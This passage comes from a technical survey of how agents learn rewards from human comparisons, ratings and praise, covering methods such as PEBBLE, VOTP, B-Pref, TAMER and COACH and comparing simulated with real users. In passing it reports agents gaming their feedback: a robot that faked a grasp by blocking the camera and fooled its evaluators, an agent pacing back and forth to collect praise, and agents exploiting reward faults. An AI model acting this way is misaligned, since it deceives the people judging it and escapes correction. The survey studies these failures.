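Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods on 15 people in simulations and 12 with a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and preferred the behaviour learned from them in the two tasks where they judged it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that the information-gain method also learned faster from simulated users, even when they could answer "about equal". This is good evidence that easy questions teach more, at least with a handful of features that researchers have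 chosen. The people in the 2019 study also ranked those features before they began, to encourage consistent answers, which a user at home would not normally do.

The advantage is less certain with neural networks, where the agent can only approximate its own uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik compared several ways of scoring questions across five ways of estimating uncertainty. Only information gain always did at least as well as picking questions at random. When they replaced simulated answers with crowd labels, none of the methods fitted the labels well, which they attributed to the annotators' differing preferences. The upper limit of one bit per answer applies to one person with one set of aims.

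An agent can also ask fewer questions if it starts from what the user has already specified. In Wilde and colleagues' study, users drew traffic rules for a transport robot on a map of an industrial site, including one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. The robot then asked them to choose between pairs of routes, some of which broke a rule to save time. Within 20 choices, the revised rules improved the robot's performance by 14% on average, and the gains were largest for users whose original rules had slowed it most. Twenty answers could not have conveyed all those rules from scratch, but they only had to show which rules the user would relax and for how much time saved.

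### One formula for many kinds of feedback

The idea that all feedback is a choice among options also lets an agent combine comparisons with other kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues write it as a single formula:

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

Here r is the user's reward, c is what the user did, and the sum runs over every option c′ that the user had. The function ψ translates each option into behaviour that r can be applied to, since a nudge or a sentence has no reward itself. When the options are two clips, the formula reduces to the one for comparisons. For other feedback, most of the work is deciding what the options were and which behaviour each one represented.

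| Feedback | Options the user had | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two clips | the clip itself |
| Demonstration | every trajectory the user could have shown | the trajectory itself |
| Correction | every possible nudge | the agent's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| "Good" or "bad" | the two buttons | for "good", what the agent did; for "bad", what the user had expected |
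| Instruction | every instruction the user might have given | all trajectories that fit the words, equally likely |
| Written reward | every reward the designer might have written | the behaviour it produces in training |

An agent can interpret feedback better by considering the options the teacher did not choose. A robot that stands still obeys "do not go into the water", but a user who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The available options also limit how much one piece of feedback can convey. A button press carries at most one bit. A 36-step lap with five possible actions at each step could in principle carry 36 log₂(5), or about 84 bits, though the agent could have predicted much of it.

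The agent can combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each piece depends only on the reward and not on the others. It can also calculate which kind of feedback would be most informative and ask for that. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were best at the start, when the agent knew little, and comparisons were best later for fine-tuning. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) also recommends collecting demonstrations first and then using them to choose comparisons.

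Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may be wrong about which options the user was choosing from. Suppose a user steers the agent the long way round because they haven't noticed a door. An agent that counts the door among the options concludes that the user dislikes it. Comparisons avoid this problem because the user sees both options, which is a reason to use them even though each one gives so little information.

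### Practice

Even an agent that knows exactly what the user wants has to practise to find out how to do it. Comparisons contain less information than reward numbers, so one might expect learning from them to take more practice. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that it need not. Their method stands between the user and any ordinary learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards:

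1. The agent keeps a list of every reward function that fits the answers so far, and sets aside one recorded clip as a reference.
2. When the algorithm needs a reward for something new, the agent checks whether the functions on the list roughly agree about how much better or worse it is than the reference.
3. If they agree, the agent uses their figure and asks nobody.
4. If they disagree, the user compares the new clip with the reference many times. The agent turns the share of wins into a difference in reward and removes the functions that do not fit.

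The algorithm needs exactly as much practice as it would with a written reward. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward is and how good the policy has to be, and doesn't grow just because the environment is hard to explore. The algorithm would lose this advantage if it asked about everything the agent does, because the user's work would grow with every hour of practice. Learning the whole reward before practice begins would also lose the advantage, because the agent would first have to explore widely enough to collect useful clips.

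The guarantee is about growth rates and gives no usable budget. For a reward with d features, when the user compares single steps, the number of questions grows roughly as

d²H² / (α²ε²)

where H is the number of steps in an attempt, ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best return, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that converts a difference in reward into a probability of choosing the better option. Take eight features, 36 steps, rewards of at most 1 per step and a shortfall of 3.6, a tenth of the highest possible return. With α at most ¼, as in the noisy-rational model with β = 1, the formula gives at least 100,000 questions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The information-theoretic minimum was between 53 and a few hundred. The two calculations demand different kinds of accuracy, but a gap this wide means that theory says little about how many answers a real user would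 have to give.

The saving also depends on a simple reward. If each of the 500 cell-action pairs in the 100-cell room has its own unrelated reward, the same formula gives 400 million questions, more than the number of practice steps. Comparing whole trajectories requires even more questions, because returns can then differ by as much as 36, where the curve is almost flat, and 1/α² rises from 16 to about 10³¹.

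Other assumptions are harder to meet. The user's true reward must be among the candidates, and the agent must know the curve exactly. Wang and colleagues proved that comparisons may not determine the best policy if the agent doesn't know the curve, or if the user never makes a mistake. Their method also requires the user's errors to be independent each time they judge the same pair, but a real person would remember their last answer. They raise a similar doubt about their result for rankings. In theory, ranking several clips at once cuts the number of questions roughly in proportion to the number of clips, but only if a person could rank many copies of the same two clips independently.

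People's preferences can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No reward function can represent such preferences. For these cases, Wang and colleagues look for a policy, possibly a random mixture, that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. If the user's preferences among three patrols formed a symmetrical circle, the agent would perform each a third of the time, which may not be what the user wanted.

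Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, analyse regret, the total amount by which the policies tried during learning fall short of the best one. In each of T rounds the agent tries two policies, and the user says which trajectory was better. If the agent already knows how its actions affect the environment, regret grows roughly as d√T, where d is the number of features. The average shortfall therefore falls as 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many answers. If the agent must also learn how the environment works, there is additional regret that grows with the number of states and actions. The features can describe a whole trajectory, such as whether it visited the corners in order, so the method can handle a patrol that no memoryless reward expresses. But someone has to supply those features, the user's score must be a weighted sum of them, and the user's answers must fit the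 noisy-rational model. The user also answers in every round, so here human effort does grow with practice.

### Rewards for places the agent has not seen

A user who has taught an agent in one building would like it to behave well in the next. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose which of several environments an expert should demonstrate in. The agent first goes through them in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks those where a demonstration would most reduce its remaining uncertainty about the reward. After n demonstrations, the agent's performance shortfall in the worst of these environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, so halving it takes only twice as many demonstrations. This is because, near the best policy, the loss in performance from a small error in the reward is proportional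 to the square of that error. After the opening phase, the rate doesn't depend on the number of environments.

For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term that no number of demonstrations within the set reduces. This term covers the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but had no effect in the old ones. In the wet-floor example, more demonstrations on the wet floor would not separate the value of the cell ahead from that of the puddle, but one on a dry floor might.

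Villin and colleagues tested the method with a simulated expert in small environments. With 100 mazes to choose from, a version that skipped the opening phase needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of 100 demonstrations on mazes taken in turn. This version often chose mazes in which the simulated expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which revealed that all the cells it could reach were worth the same. A person in an unsolvable maze would more likely search for an exit or give up, so part of the reduction in demonstrations may depend on using a simulated expert. The proofs assume an expert who acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness, and the error bound grows as the expert falls further short of this.

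### A little feedback and a great deal of practice

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience, with human data playing a smaller part. A little human input would then have to guide a lot of practice. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes a mechanism for this in which the agent gradually adjusts its reward function as the user gives feedback, adding measurements that become relevant and dropping those that no longer are.

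The theory supports part of this. If what the user wants is some combination of the available measurements, the agent needs only a limited amount of information, and Wang and colleagues' result shows that the number of questions need not grow with the amount of practice. But the agent can go wrong when the measurements leave out something the user cares about. A fitness-coaching agent, for example, might track heart rate, sleep and steps but not whether its user still enjoys running. The agent stops asking questions once all the reward functions on its list agree, even if they are all wrong.

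More practice makes such a flaw more harmful, because the agent is more likely to find it. Suppose one in every thousand behaviours the agent might try exploits a fault in its reward. An agent that tries 100 behaviours at random has about a 10% chance of finding one, while an agent that tries 10,000 is almost certain to. The reward and its average error are the same in both cases. A user who checked 50 random clips beforehand would have had only a 5% chance of seeing the problem.

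The natural response is to keep giving feedback, since an agent that exploits a fault also exposes it to the user. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on revising a proxy supports this, but it requires that the world change slowly between revisions and that the user can tell what matters most. The first requirement is hard to meet when the agent practises much faster than anyone can review its behaviour, and the second fails when the agent finds faults the user can't recognise.

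Supporters of the proposal would need to show that the number of corrections stays small as practice increases tenfold and a hundredfold. Ordinary users would have to give the feedback, and the outcome would have to be assessed with a separate measure hidden from the agent. Evidence against the proposal would be that the outcome gets worse with more practice even while users keep correcting the agent. Results about a fixed reward, including most theorems on reward hacking, do not settle whether this happens.

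## Experiments with simulated users: learning a reward from comparisons

Theoretical estimates of the number of answers an agent needs range from about fifty to hundreds of thousands. Experiments give firmer figures, but most use simulated users, whose answers come from the reward function of a benchmark (a standard test task). The agent sees only the answers, and experimenters can afterwards measure its performance using the reward function it had to infer.

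### Learning a reward from short clips

Most of these experiments build on the method of Christiano and colleagues, in which three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent practises, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. A program takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows them to the user. The user picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the program drops the question.
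3. The program fits the reward model to the answers, and the agent carries on with the updated model.

The reward model is a neural network that assigns a number to each step. The program adds up these numbers over each clip and puts the two totals into the noisy-rational formula, which gives the probability that the user will choose each clip. It then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

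loss = −Σ log P(clip the user chose)

The sum runs over the answers, and a tie counts as half a choice for each clip. An answer adds 0.31 to the loss if the model gave the chosen clip a 73% chance, and 1.31 if it gave that clip a 27% chance. Reducing the loss raises the numbers for steps in chosen clips and lowers them for steps in rejected ones. One answer cannot identify the step that made a clip better, but a step that repeatedly appears in chosen clips ends up with a high number.

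To choose its questions, the program trains three networks, each on a different random sample of the answers. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, has each network predict the user's choice, and asks the user to compare the pairs on which the predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

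They also removed hints that an agent could have learned from without any feedback. Episodes of the robot tasks usually end when the robot falls over, and Atari games display the score, so they kept the episodes running and blacked out the score.

### What the 2017 experiments needed

The first tests used eight simulated robots that had to run, hop, reach or balance. With 700 simulated answers per task, agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400, they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier for behaviour that leads to success. A quarter of the questions concerned the random movements of an untrained agent. The rest were asked throughout training, at a rate that had halved by the two-millionth step.

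Human contractors also gave 700 answers per task, which were between half as useful and just as useful as simulated answers, depending on the task. On a four-legged robot, the contractors' answers worked better than the simulated ones, apparently because they were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. But each human result comes from a single run, while each simulated result is an average of five, so chance may explain some of the differences.

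The seven Atari games needed more feedback and more practice. Contractors gave 5,500 answers per game, and the agents practised for 50 million steps, or about 39 days of continuous play at 15 steps a second. The contractors' answers usually worked as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. In Qbert, the agent that learned from people never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent that learned from them outscored one trained on the game's own score.

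No simulated user could teach the third kind of task, because nobody had a reward function for it. The researchers taught a one-legged robot to backflip in less than an hour by giving 900 answers. In that time, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, but it produced a less elegant flip. The same people designed the method, gave the answers and judged the result, so this is evidence that comparisons can convey a backflip, but not that an untrained person could have taught it.

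Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing. They concluded that further reducing the number of human answers needed would soon bring little benefit. That holds for a simulator, where an agent can spend 70 hours falling over at little expense.

The timing of the questions mattered a great deal. In Pong, when simulated users answered only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies became extremely long. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and there were no later answers to correct it.

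The method later became standard for training language models. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only with supervised learning.

### Using fewer answers

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, tackled two kinds of waste in the 2017 method. One is in the early questions. An untrained agent only twitches, so the user has little to choose between. PEBBLE lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps before it asks anything, with a temporary reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

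r = log(distance from the present state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far)

The agent earns the most reward for reaching states unlike any it has visited, so it learns to move in varied ways and the user's first answers provide more information.

Training can also waste the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that discard experience soon after using it, because the reward model that scored it has since changed. PEBBLE keeps all the agent's experience and recalculates every stored reward whenever the model changes. If new answers show that the user wants a robot to stand up, an old recording in which it happened to do so becomes useful again.

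On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE needed 1,400 simulated answers to match an agent trained on the true reward with the same learning algorithm. An updated version of the 2017 method, given as many answers or more, did not match an agent trained on the true reward with its own learning algorithm. For robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, the budgets ranged from 2,500 to 50,000 simulated answers. At the three to five seconds per answer that contractors took in 2017, 50,000 answers would take a person 42 to 69 hours. The paper presents the work as a step towards letting anyone teach robots, including non-experts, but its only human trainers were its authors. They taught a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in the 2017 work, though nobody measured the two flips on a common scale.

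In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) reduced the number of answers needed from the user by first training the reward model on earlier tasks. A reward model for opening windows and drawers already contains much of what one for opening doors requires, such as a higher value for moving towards the handle. Their method uses meta-learning to find starting weights from which a few training steps produce a good reward model for any of ten earlier tasks. On a new task, it adapts these weights to the user's answers. After each round of questions, it starts again from the same weights and adapts them to all the answers so far.

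With a twentieth of the comparisons in PEBBLE's largest budget for each task, this method succeeded nearly every time on almost all of six new robot-arm tasks. But preparing it took 1.5 million simulated comparisons, 6,000 for each of 25 variations of each earlier task. Existing reward functions supplied all the answers, so a new user benefits only if someone has already specified many similar tasks. Hejna and Sadigh also expect that starting from scratch would be better for a very different task.

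In all these methods the agent has to act before anyone can judge its behaviour, which is a problem if the behaviour is dangerous. ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoids this by having the user score imaginary trajectories. It first learns from recordings how the environment responds to actions, then generates four kinds of trajectory: those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those unlike anything the user has scored before.

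The trajectories with the highest predicted reward are particularly useful for finding faults in the reward model. They would expose the overrated doorway from the earlier example, so the user could correct the model before any agent acted on it. In tests with simulated users on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game, the method learned to recognise unsafe states and corrected reward hacking before deployment. A real user would also have to judge whether a generated clip shows something that could really happen, and the method needs recordings that cover dangerous situations well enough for it to generate clips of them.

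### Feedback efficiency in 2026

The newest methods need far fewer answers, mostly because they start with more information. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used ten simulated answers per task in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, VOTP, uses a neural network that has already learned from a large collection of videos to place similar clips close together. VOTP matches clips the user has judged with unjudged clips and copies the judgements to them.

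Suppose the user preferred clip A to clip B, and the method has to guess the preference between X and Y. It divides a total weight of 1 among the possible matches so that similar clips get more. Say A–X and B–Y get 0.4 each, and A–Y and B–X get 0.1 each. The evidence that X is better than Y is the product of the first two weights minus the product of the other two:

0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15

A perfect match would score 0.25, so the normalised score is 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. The method discards guesses with scores close to zero and trains a reward model on the rest together with the ten real answers. It used 10,000 unjudged pairs for each walking or running task and 50,000 for each robot-arm task, so an error in one of the ten answers could spread to thousands of guesses. The video network must also detect what the user cares about, but two grips that look alike on video may differ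 in how hard they squeeze.

Zhou and Biyik, whose reward models learned from 60 simulated answers, worked instead on choosing questions. Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble takes a lot of computation because each network must be trained separately. Zhou and Biyik let the network's weights vary in only a few directions and updated the weights and their uncertainty after each answer with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements. This was much faster than the alternatives they tested and needed no more answers.

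Each answer can also provide more information. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had users grade one clip at a time, for instance as bad, neutral or good. A grade on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits, whereas a comparison carries at most one and can't show that both clips are poor. Their method, R4, takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted return and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its grade. If three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the average penalty is 2/3. In simulation, R4 matched or outperformed earlier methods based on grades or comparisons. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that users grade without error.

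The table gives the number of simulated answers for each method and the other information it used.

| Method | Simulated answers per task | Other sources of information |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 350 to 1,400 | the agent's own practice |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE), walking and running | 400 to 1,400 | practice, with exploration first |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE), robot arm | 2,500 to 50,000 | practice, with exploration first |
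| Hejna and Sadigh, robot arm | a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budget | practice, and 1.5 million comparisons on earlier tasks |
| Zhou and Biyik | 60, after a warm-up set | recordings, some of expert behaviour |
| Luu and colleagues (VOTP) | 10 | recordings and a pretrained video network |

The last two methods learn from recordings, so someone must already have made a robot do roughly the right thing many times. The figures therefore don't show that feedback efficiency improved seventyfold between 2017 and 2026. Learning from recordings may suit a factory with years of logs, but a person who wants to teach a new robot a new task is closer to the situation in the first three rows. Luu and colleagues write that learning a reward often takes hundreds to thousands of comparisons.

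### When the simulated user makes mistakes

Most of these simulated users always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with less reliable ones, each with a single fault or habit:

- one chooses by the noisy-rational formula with β = 1, so close calls often go wrong;
- one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the question;
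- one skips the question if neither clip shows the desired behaviour;
- one calls a tie if the clips are about equally good;
- one is short-sighted and gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it.

They tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did poorly with the two users who gave wrong answers. A 10% error rate should be manageable in principle, because the information limit implies that it slightly less than doubles the number of questions needed. But a neural network can fit the wrong answers along with the right ones. Label smoothing, a standard technique that treats every answer as slightly uncertain, did not help.

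Allowing skips and ties did no harm, and on the difficult four-legged walking task it worked better than forcing a choice for every pair. A likely reason is that a forced choice makes the reward model separate two clips that are practically the same, while a tie correctly trains it to value them about equally. Adding buttons for "about equal" and "can't tell" to the user interface is therefore an easy improvement.

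The short-sighted user is different because its errors are consistent. It gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about 65% of the weight and the first step almost none. This should matter little for steady walking, where the end of a clip looks like the beginning. It would matter more if a robot knocked over a glass early in the clip and then finished neatly. Lee and colleagues' conclusions concern wrong answers and do not show how much harm short-sightedness does.

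Other researchers have adopted these simulated users. *RIME* (2024), a method for noisy preferences, uses the same definitions, including the user who reverses a fixed share of answers at random. Progress on such tests shows that a method can cope with these kinds of errors, but people may make different ones.

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) inferred a single reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops, using a separate error model for each. They tested the method's robustness by making the simulated user far less reliable than the agent assumed. For comparisons, the agent assumed that the user would pick the better of two options one point apart 99% of the time, but the answers were close to random. The table shows how much of its normal performance the agent kept on two small grid maps.

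| Corrupted feedback | Agent uses only that kind | Agent uses all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 25–79% | 90% |
| Demonstrations | 10–19% | 38–50% |
| Ratings | 51–72% | 100% |
| Emergency stops | 22–35% | 90–100% |
| All four | – | 43–50% |

Combining types of feedback protected the agent well unless the demonstrations were bad. On these maps, the agent received only one demonstration, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals, yet corrupting the demonstration alone did about as much damage as corrupting all the feedback. The agent assumed that the demonstrator was nearly perfect, so it treated each step of the demonstration as strong evidence. This weakness is worrying because people often find demonstrations hard to give.

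Part of the protection may come from having more feedback. In a separate test without corruption, Baur and colleagues fixed the total at 64 pieces of feedback, and on the grid maps a single informative kind often did better than a mixture. The corruptions made the simulated user noisier or changed how readily it pressed stop, but none gave it a consistent bias across all four kinds of feedback, such as a dislike of fast movement. Such a bias would make all four kinds misleading in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

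### Simulated and real users side by side

A few studies have checked their simulated results against people. Luu and colleagues recruited four participants from outside robotics, and the average score was 78.6 with simulated answers and 75.5 with human answers. Kharyal and colleagues had eight participants grade clips for two robot tasks. R4 did better than an earlier method for learning from ratings, although results varied widely between participants. The participants reported a low mental workload.

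Hejna and Sadigh's participants were less typical of ordinary users. One expert in learning from preferences did most of the human experiments, and three people familiar with robot learning gave 48 answers for each agent on a simple reaching task. Hejna and Sadigh's method beat PEBBLE for every participant, but its agents began to do worse once fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

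When the ensemble disagreed strongly about a question, the two clips often looked identical to these participants. This problem had not appeared with simulated users, which can tell such clips apart because they calculate the reward from exact joint positions. In the B-Pref experiments, picking the questions with the most disagreement had produced better agents on the four-legged walking task, even though many of the answers were ties. For people, Hejna and Sadigh added a skip button and asked more randomly chosen questions.

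Simulated users also do not capture disagreement between people. Each simulated user has only one set of preferences, so simulated tests did not reveal that the methods Zhou and Biyik compared would fit a crowd's answers poorly.

Small checks like these can show that a method works with at least some people and can expose obvious problems, such as identical clips, but they cannot show how often the method would fail. If a method succeeded with all four people in a study, a true failure rate of up to 53% would still be consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level. With eight successes out of eight, the limit is 31%. Both figures assume that the participants are a random sample of future users, which volunteers at a university rarely are. With four people, a gap of three points between two averages is too small to interpret, so the averages can be described as similar but not as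 equal.

In most of these studies, the experimenters also set the participants' goal so that they could score the result. These studies test whether people can communicate a known goal, which is easier than working out what they want.

### What a simulated user cannot reveal

A simulated user calculates its answer from the true reward, without looking at the clip. Christiano and colleagues had to remove a penalty for large forces in the robots' joints because people cannot see such forces in a video. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the human evaluators until the researchers added thick lines to the picture to help them judge depth. A program that checked the object's position would have marked every false grasp as a failure, and the experiment would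 not have revealed that the method can train agents to deceive the people watching them.

A simulated user also reproduces any mistakes in the benchmark's reward. Lee, Smith and Abbeel found that an agent trained on the standard reward for a two-legged walker got top scores while using only one leg. A simulated user with that reward would not have corrected this. After they gave 200 answers themselves, the agent walked on both legs, an improvement that the benchmark's score could not measure. When researchers judge people's accuracy by their agreement with a benchmark, some of the disagreements may come from errors in the benchmark.

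The reward in these experiments is also fixed before the first question. Kharyal and colleagues expect people's standards to shift as the agent improves, so R4 distinguishes finely between poor attempts early on and later merges them into a single low grade. People's goals can also change. Someone who asks for a backflip may see the first successful one and realise that they also care about a soft landing. Their earlier answers then describe a goal they no longer have. A method that fits all the answers together will treat the change as noise, and tests with a fixed reward don't measure how well it would recover.

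Finally, the benchmark's reward usually depends on the same positions and speeds that the agent observes, so the agent can in principle learn it. But a person at home may prefer the clip in which the robot didn't frighten the cat, and that answer will look like a random error to an agent that can't detect the cat.

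## Experiments in which people train agents with praise and criticism

The programmer decides what a simulated user's answers mean, but when a person watches an agent and presses "good" or "bad", the algorithm has to infer what the person meant. Suppose an agent used to walk straight through a puddle and now takes a slow detour round it, although a quicker way round exists. If the trainer presses "good", this could mean that the agent should collect as many such presses as it can, that the detour is the right action, or only that the detour is better than walking through the puddle.

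### What "good" could mean

The oldest approach treats each press as a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much praise as possible over time. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), a paper on teaching agents by spoken instruction, traces this approach to work by Isbell and colleagues in 2001. An agent trained this way can run into the same problem as the simulated cyclist. Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, gives the example of a trainer who praises a robot warmly for moving towards a flag and scolds it mildly for moving away. The robot can then earn more praise than scolding by stepping back and forth without ever reaching the flag. A trainer who is simply being kind to the robot would not look for this loophole, though an engineer might.

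*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) avoids the loophole by making the agent short-sighted. The agent learns to predict how much praise each action will get in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. According to the University of Texas at Austin, it ignores how its action affects later situations, so it never accepts criticism now to earn praise later. TAMER also allows for the trainer's slow reactions by spreading each piece of praise or criticism over the agent's recent actions. In the game Tetris, agents trained this way cleared more than 50 lines on average by their third game, and learned about ten times faster than the best agents that practised alone. Knox and Stone report that lay users could train agents in two tasks. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to situations described by many numbers, such as images.

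Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat a press as a label that marks the action as right or wrong. Their agent counts the labels for each action in each situation. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, and C is the share of labels that the agent assumes to be correct, then

P(action is right) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8, one "good" makes the action 80% likely to be right, and two make it 94% likely. The agent combines these probabilities with what it learns from the task's own reward. In tests on Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher, the method worked well with rare and inconsistent feedback. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels in effect turns them back into values. But the count only affects how confident the agent is that an action is right, so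 repeated praise cannot make an action worth more than reaching the goal.

All these methods assume that the same action deserves the same feedback regardless of how the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* and found it false.

### The dog that took a detour

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. After each step, the trainer gave feedback with a slider from −50 to 50, whose labels ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The feedback had no effect on the dog's behaviour, which was fixed in advance.

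Each trainer watched a dog make three runs. In the first two, one group's dog walked through the green squares, another group's took a detour that avoided them but was longer than necessary, and the last group's took the best path. In the third run, every dog took the same detour. MacGlashan and colleagues then compared the feedback that the groups gave for the first step of the third run.

The table also shows what the trainers should have done if they judged the detour only against the dog's earlier behaviour. For illustration, suppose walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best path 10.

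| The dog's first two runs | Detour compared with earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | 6 − 0 = +6 | +9.8 | +24 |
| Detour | 6 − 6 = 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best path | 6 − 10 = −4 | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers whose dog had improved praised the same step that all the others criticised. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, which could be due to fatigue. Here, all the trainers had watched the same number of runs, so fatigue cannot explain the difference.

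The evidence that people judge an action purely by comparison is weaker. If they did, the dog that took the detour three times should have received neutral feedback, but trainers criticised it at least as much as the dog that got worse (the difference was not statistically significant). Perhaps they had the best path in mind as well, or had lost patience with a dog that wasn't learning. MacGlashan and colleagues had also told the trainers whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have changed their expectations. The paper does not report how many people took part.

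### Why praise should fade

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), interprets feedback as an estimate of the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the return it can expect if it behaves as usual from s onward. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse action a is than what the agent usually does in s.

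As an agent improves, the best action has less advantage over its usual behaviour. Suppose the agent takes the best path, worth 10, with probability p, and otherwise walks through the green squares, worth 0. Its usual behaviour is then worth 10p, so the advantage of the best path is 10(1 − p). This falls from 9 when the agent takes the best path a tenth of the time to 0 when it always does. A trainer follows the same pattern when they stop praising a dog that has learned to sit on command. The same calculation explains why a trainer might first praise a mediocre action and later criticise it, as people did with the detour.

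COACH changes the policy directly, without first learning a reward:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, f is the feedback, and α sets the size of the change. The last term is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely in state s. For example, suppose an agent chooses between two actions by assigning each a score, with α = 1. If both actions start out equally likely, one "good" raises the chance of the praised action from 50% to 73%, and a second raises it to 82%. A "bad" at the start would instead lower the chance of the criticised action to 27%. The policy doesn't change when the trainer gives no feedback, so a satisfied trainer can stop giving it.

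If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this is a standard policy gradient method, and MacGlashan and colleagues showed that it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. A real trainer can't calculate the advantage, because it depends on what the agent would do in situations the trainer may never have watched. The trainer has to estimate how the agent tends to act from what it has done so far.

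In live training, the algorithm also has to work out which action the trainer meant. People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after an action, so COACH applies the feedback to what the agent was doing a moment earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, so that one piece of feedback can reinforce a whole sequence.

### Matching the algorithm to the teacher

MacGlashan and colleagues compared three algorithms on a small grid, using three kinds of simulated feedback. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, treated the feedback as rewards to accumulate.

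| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the goal, penalty for forbidden cells | learned well | could fail to learn | did poorly without an eligibility trace, reasonably with one |
| Praise for every correct action | failed, because it earned more by not finishing | learned well | learned almost as well as TAMER |
| Advantage over current behaviour | mostly floundered | never improved in 29% of runs | learned best |

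Each algorithm did well with the feedback it was designed for, but COACH was the least sensitive to a change of teacher. The experiment doesn't show which row is closest to a real person's feedback.

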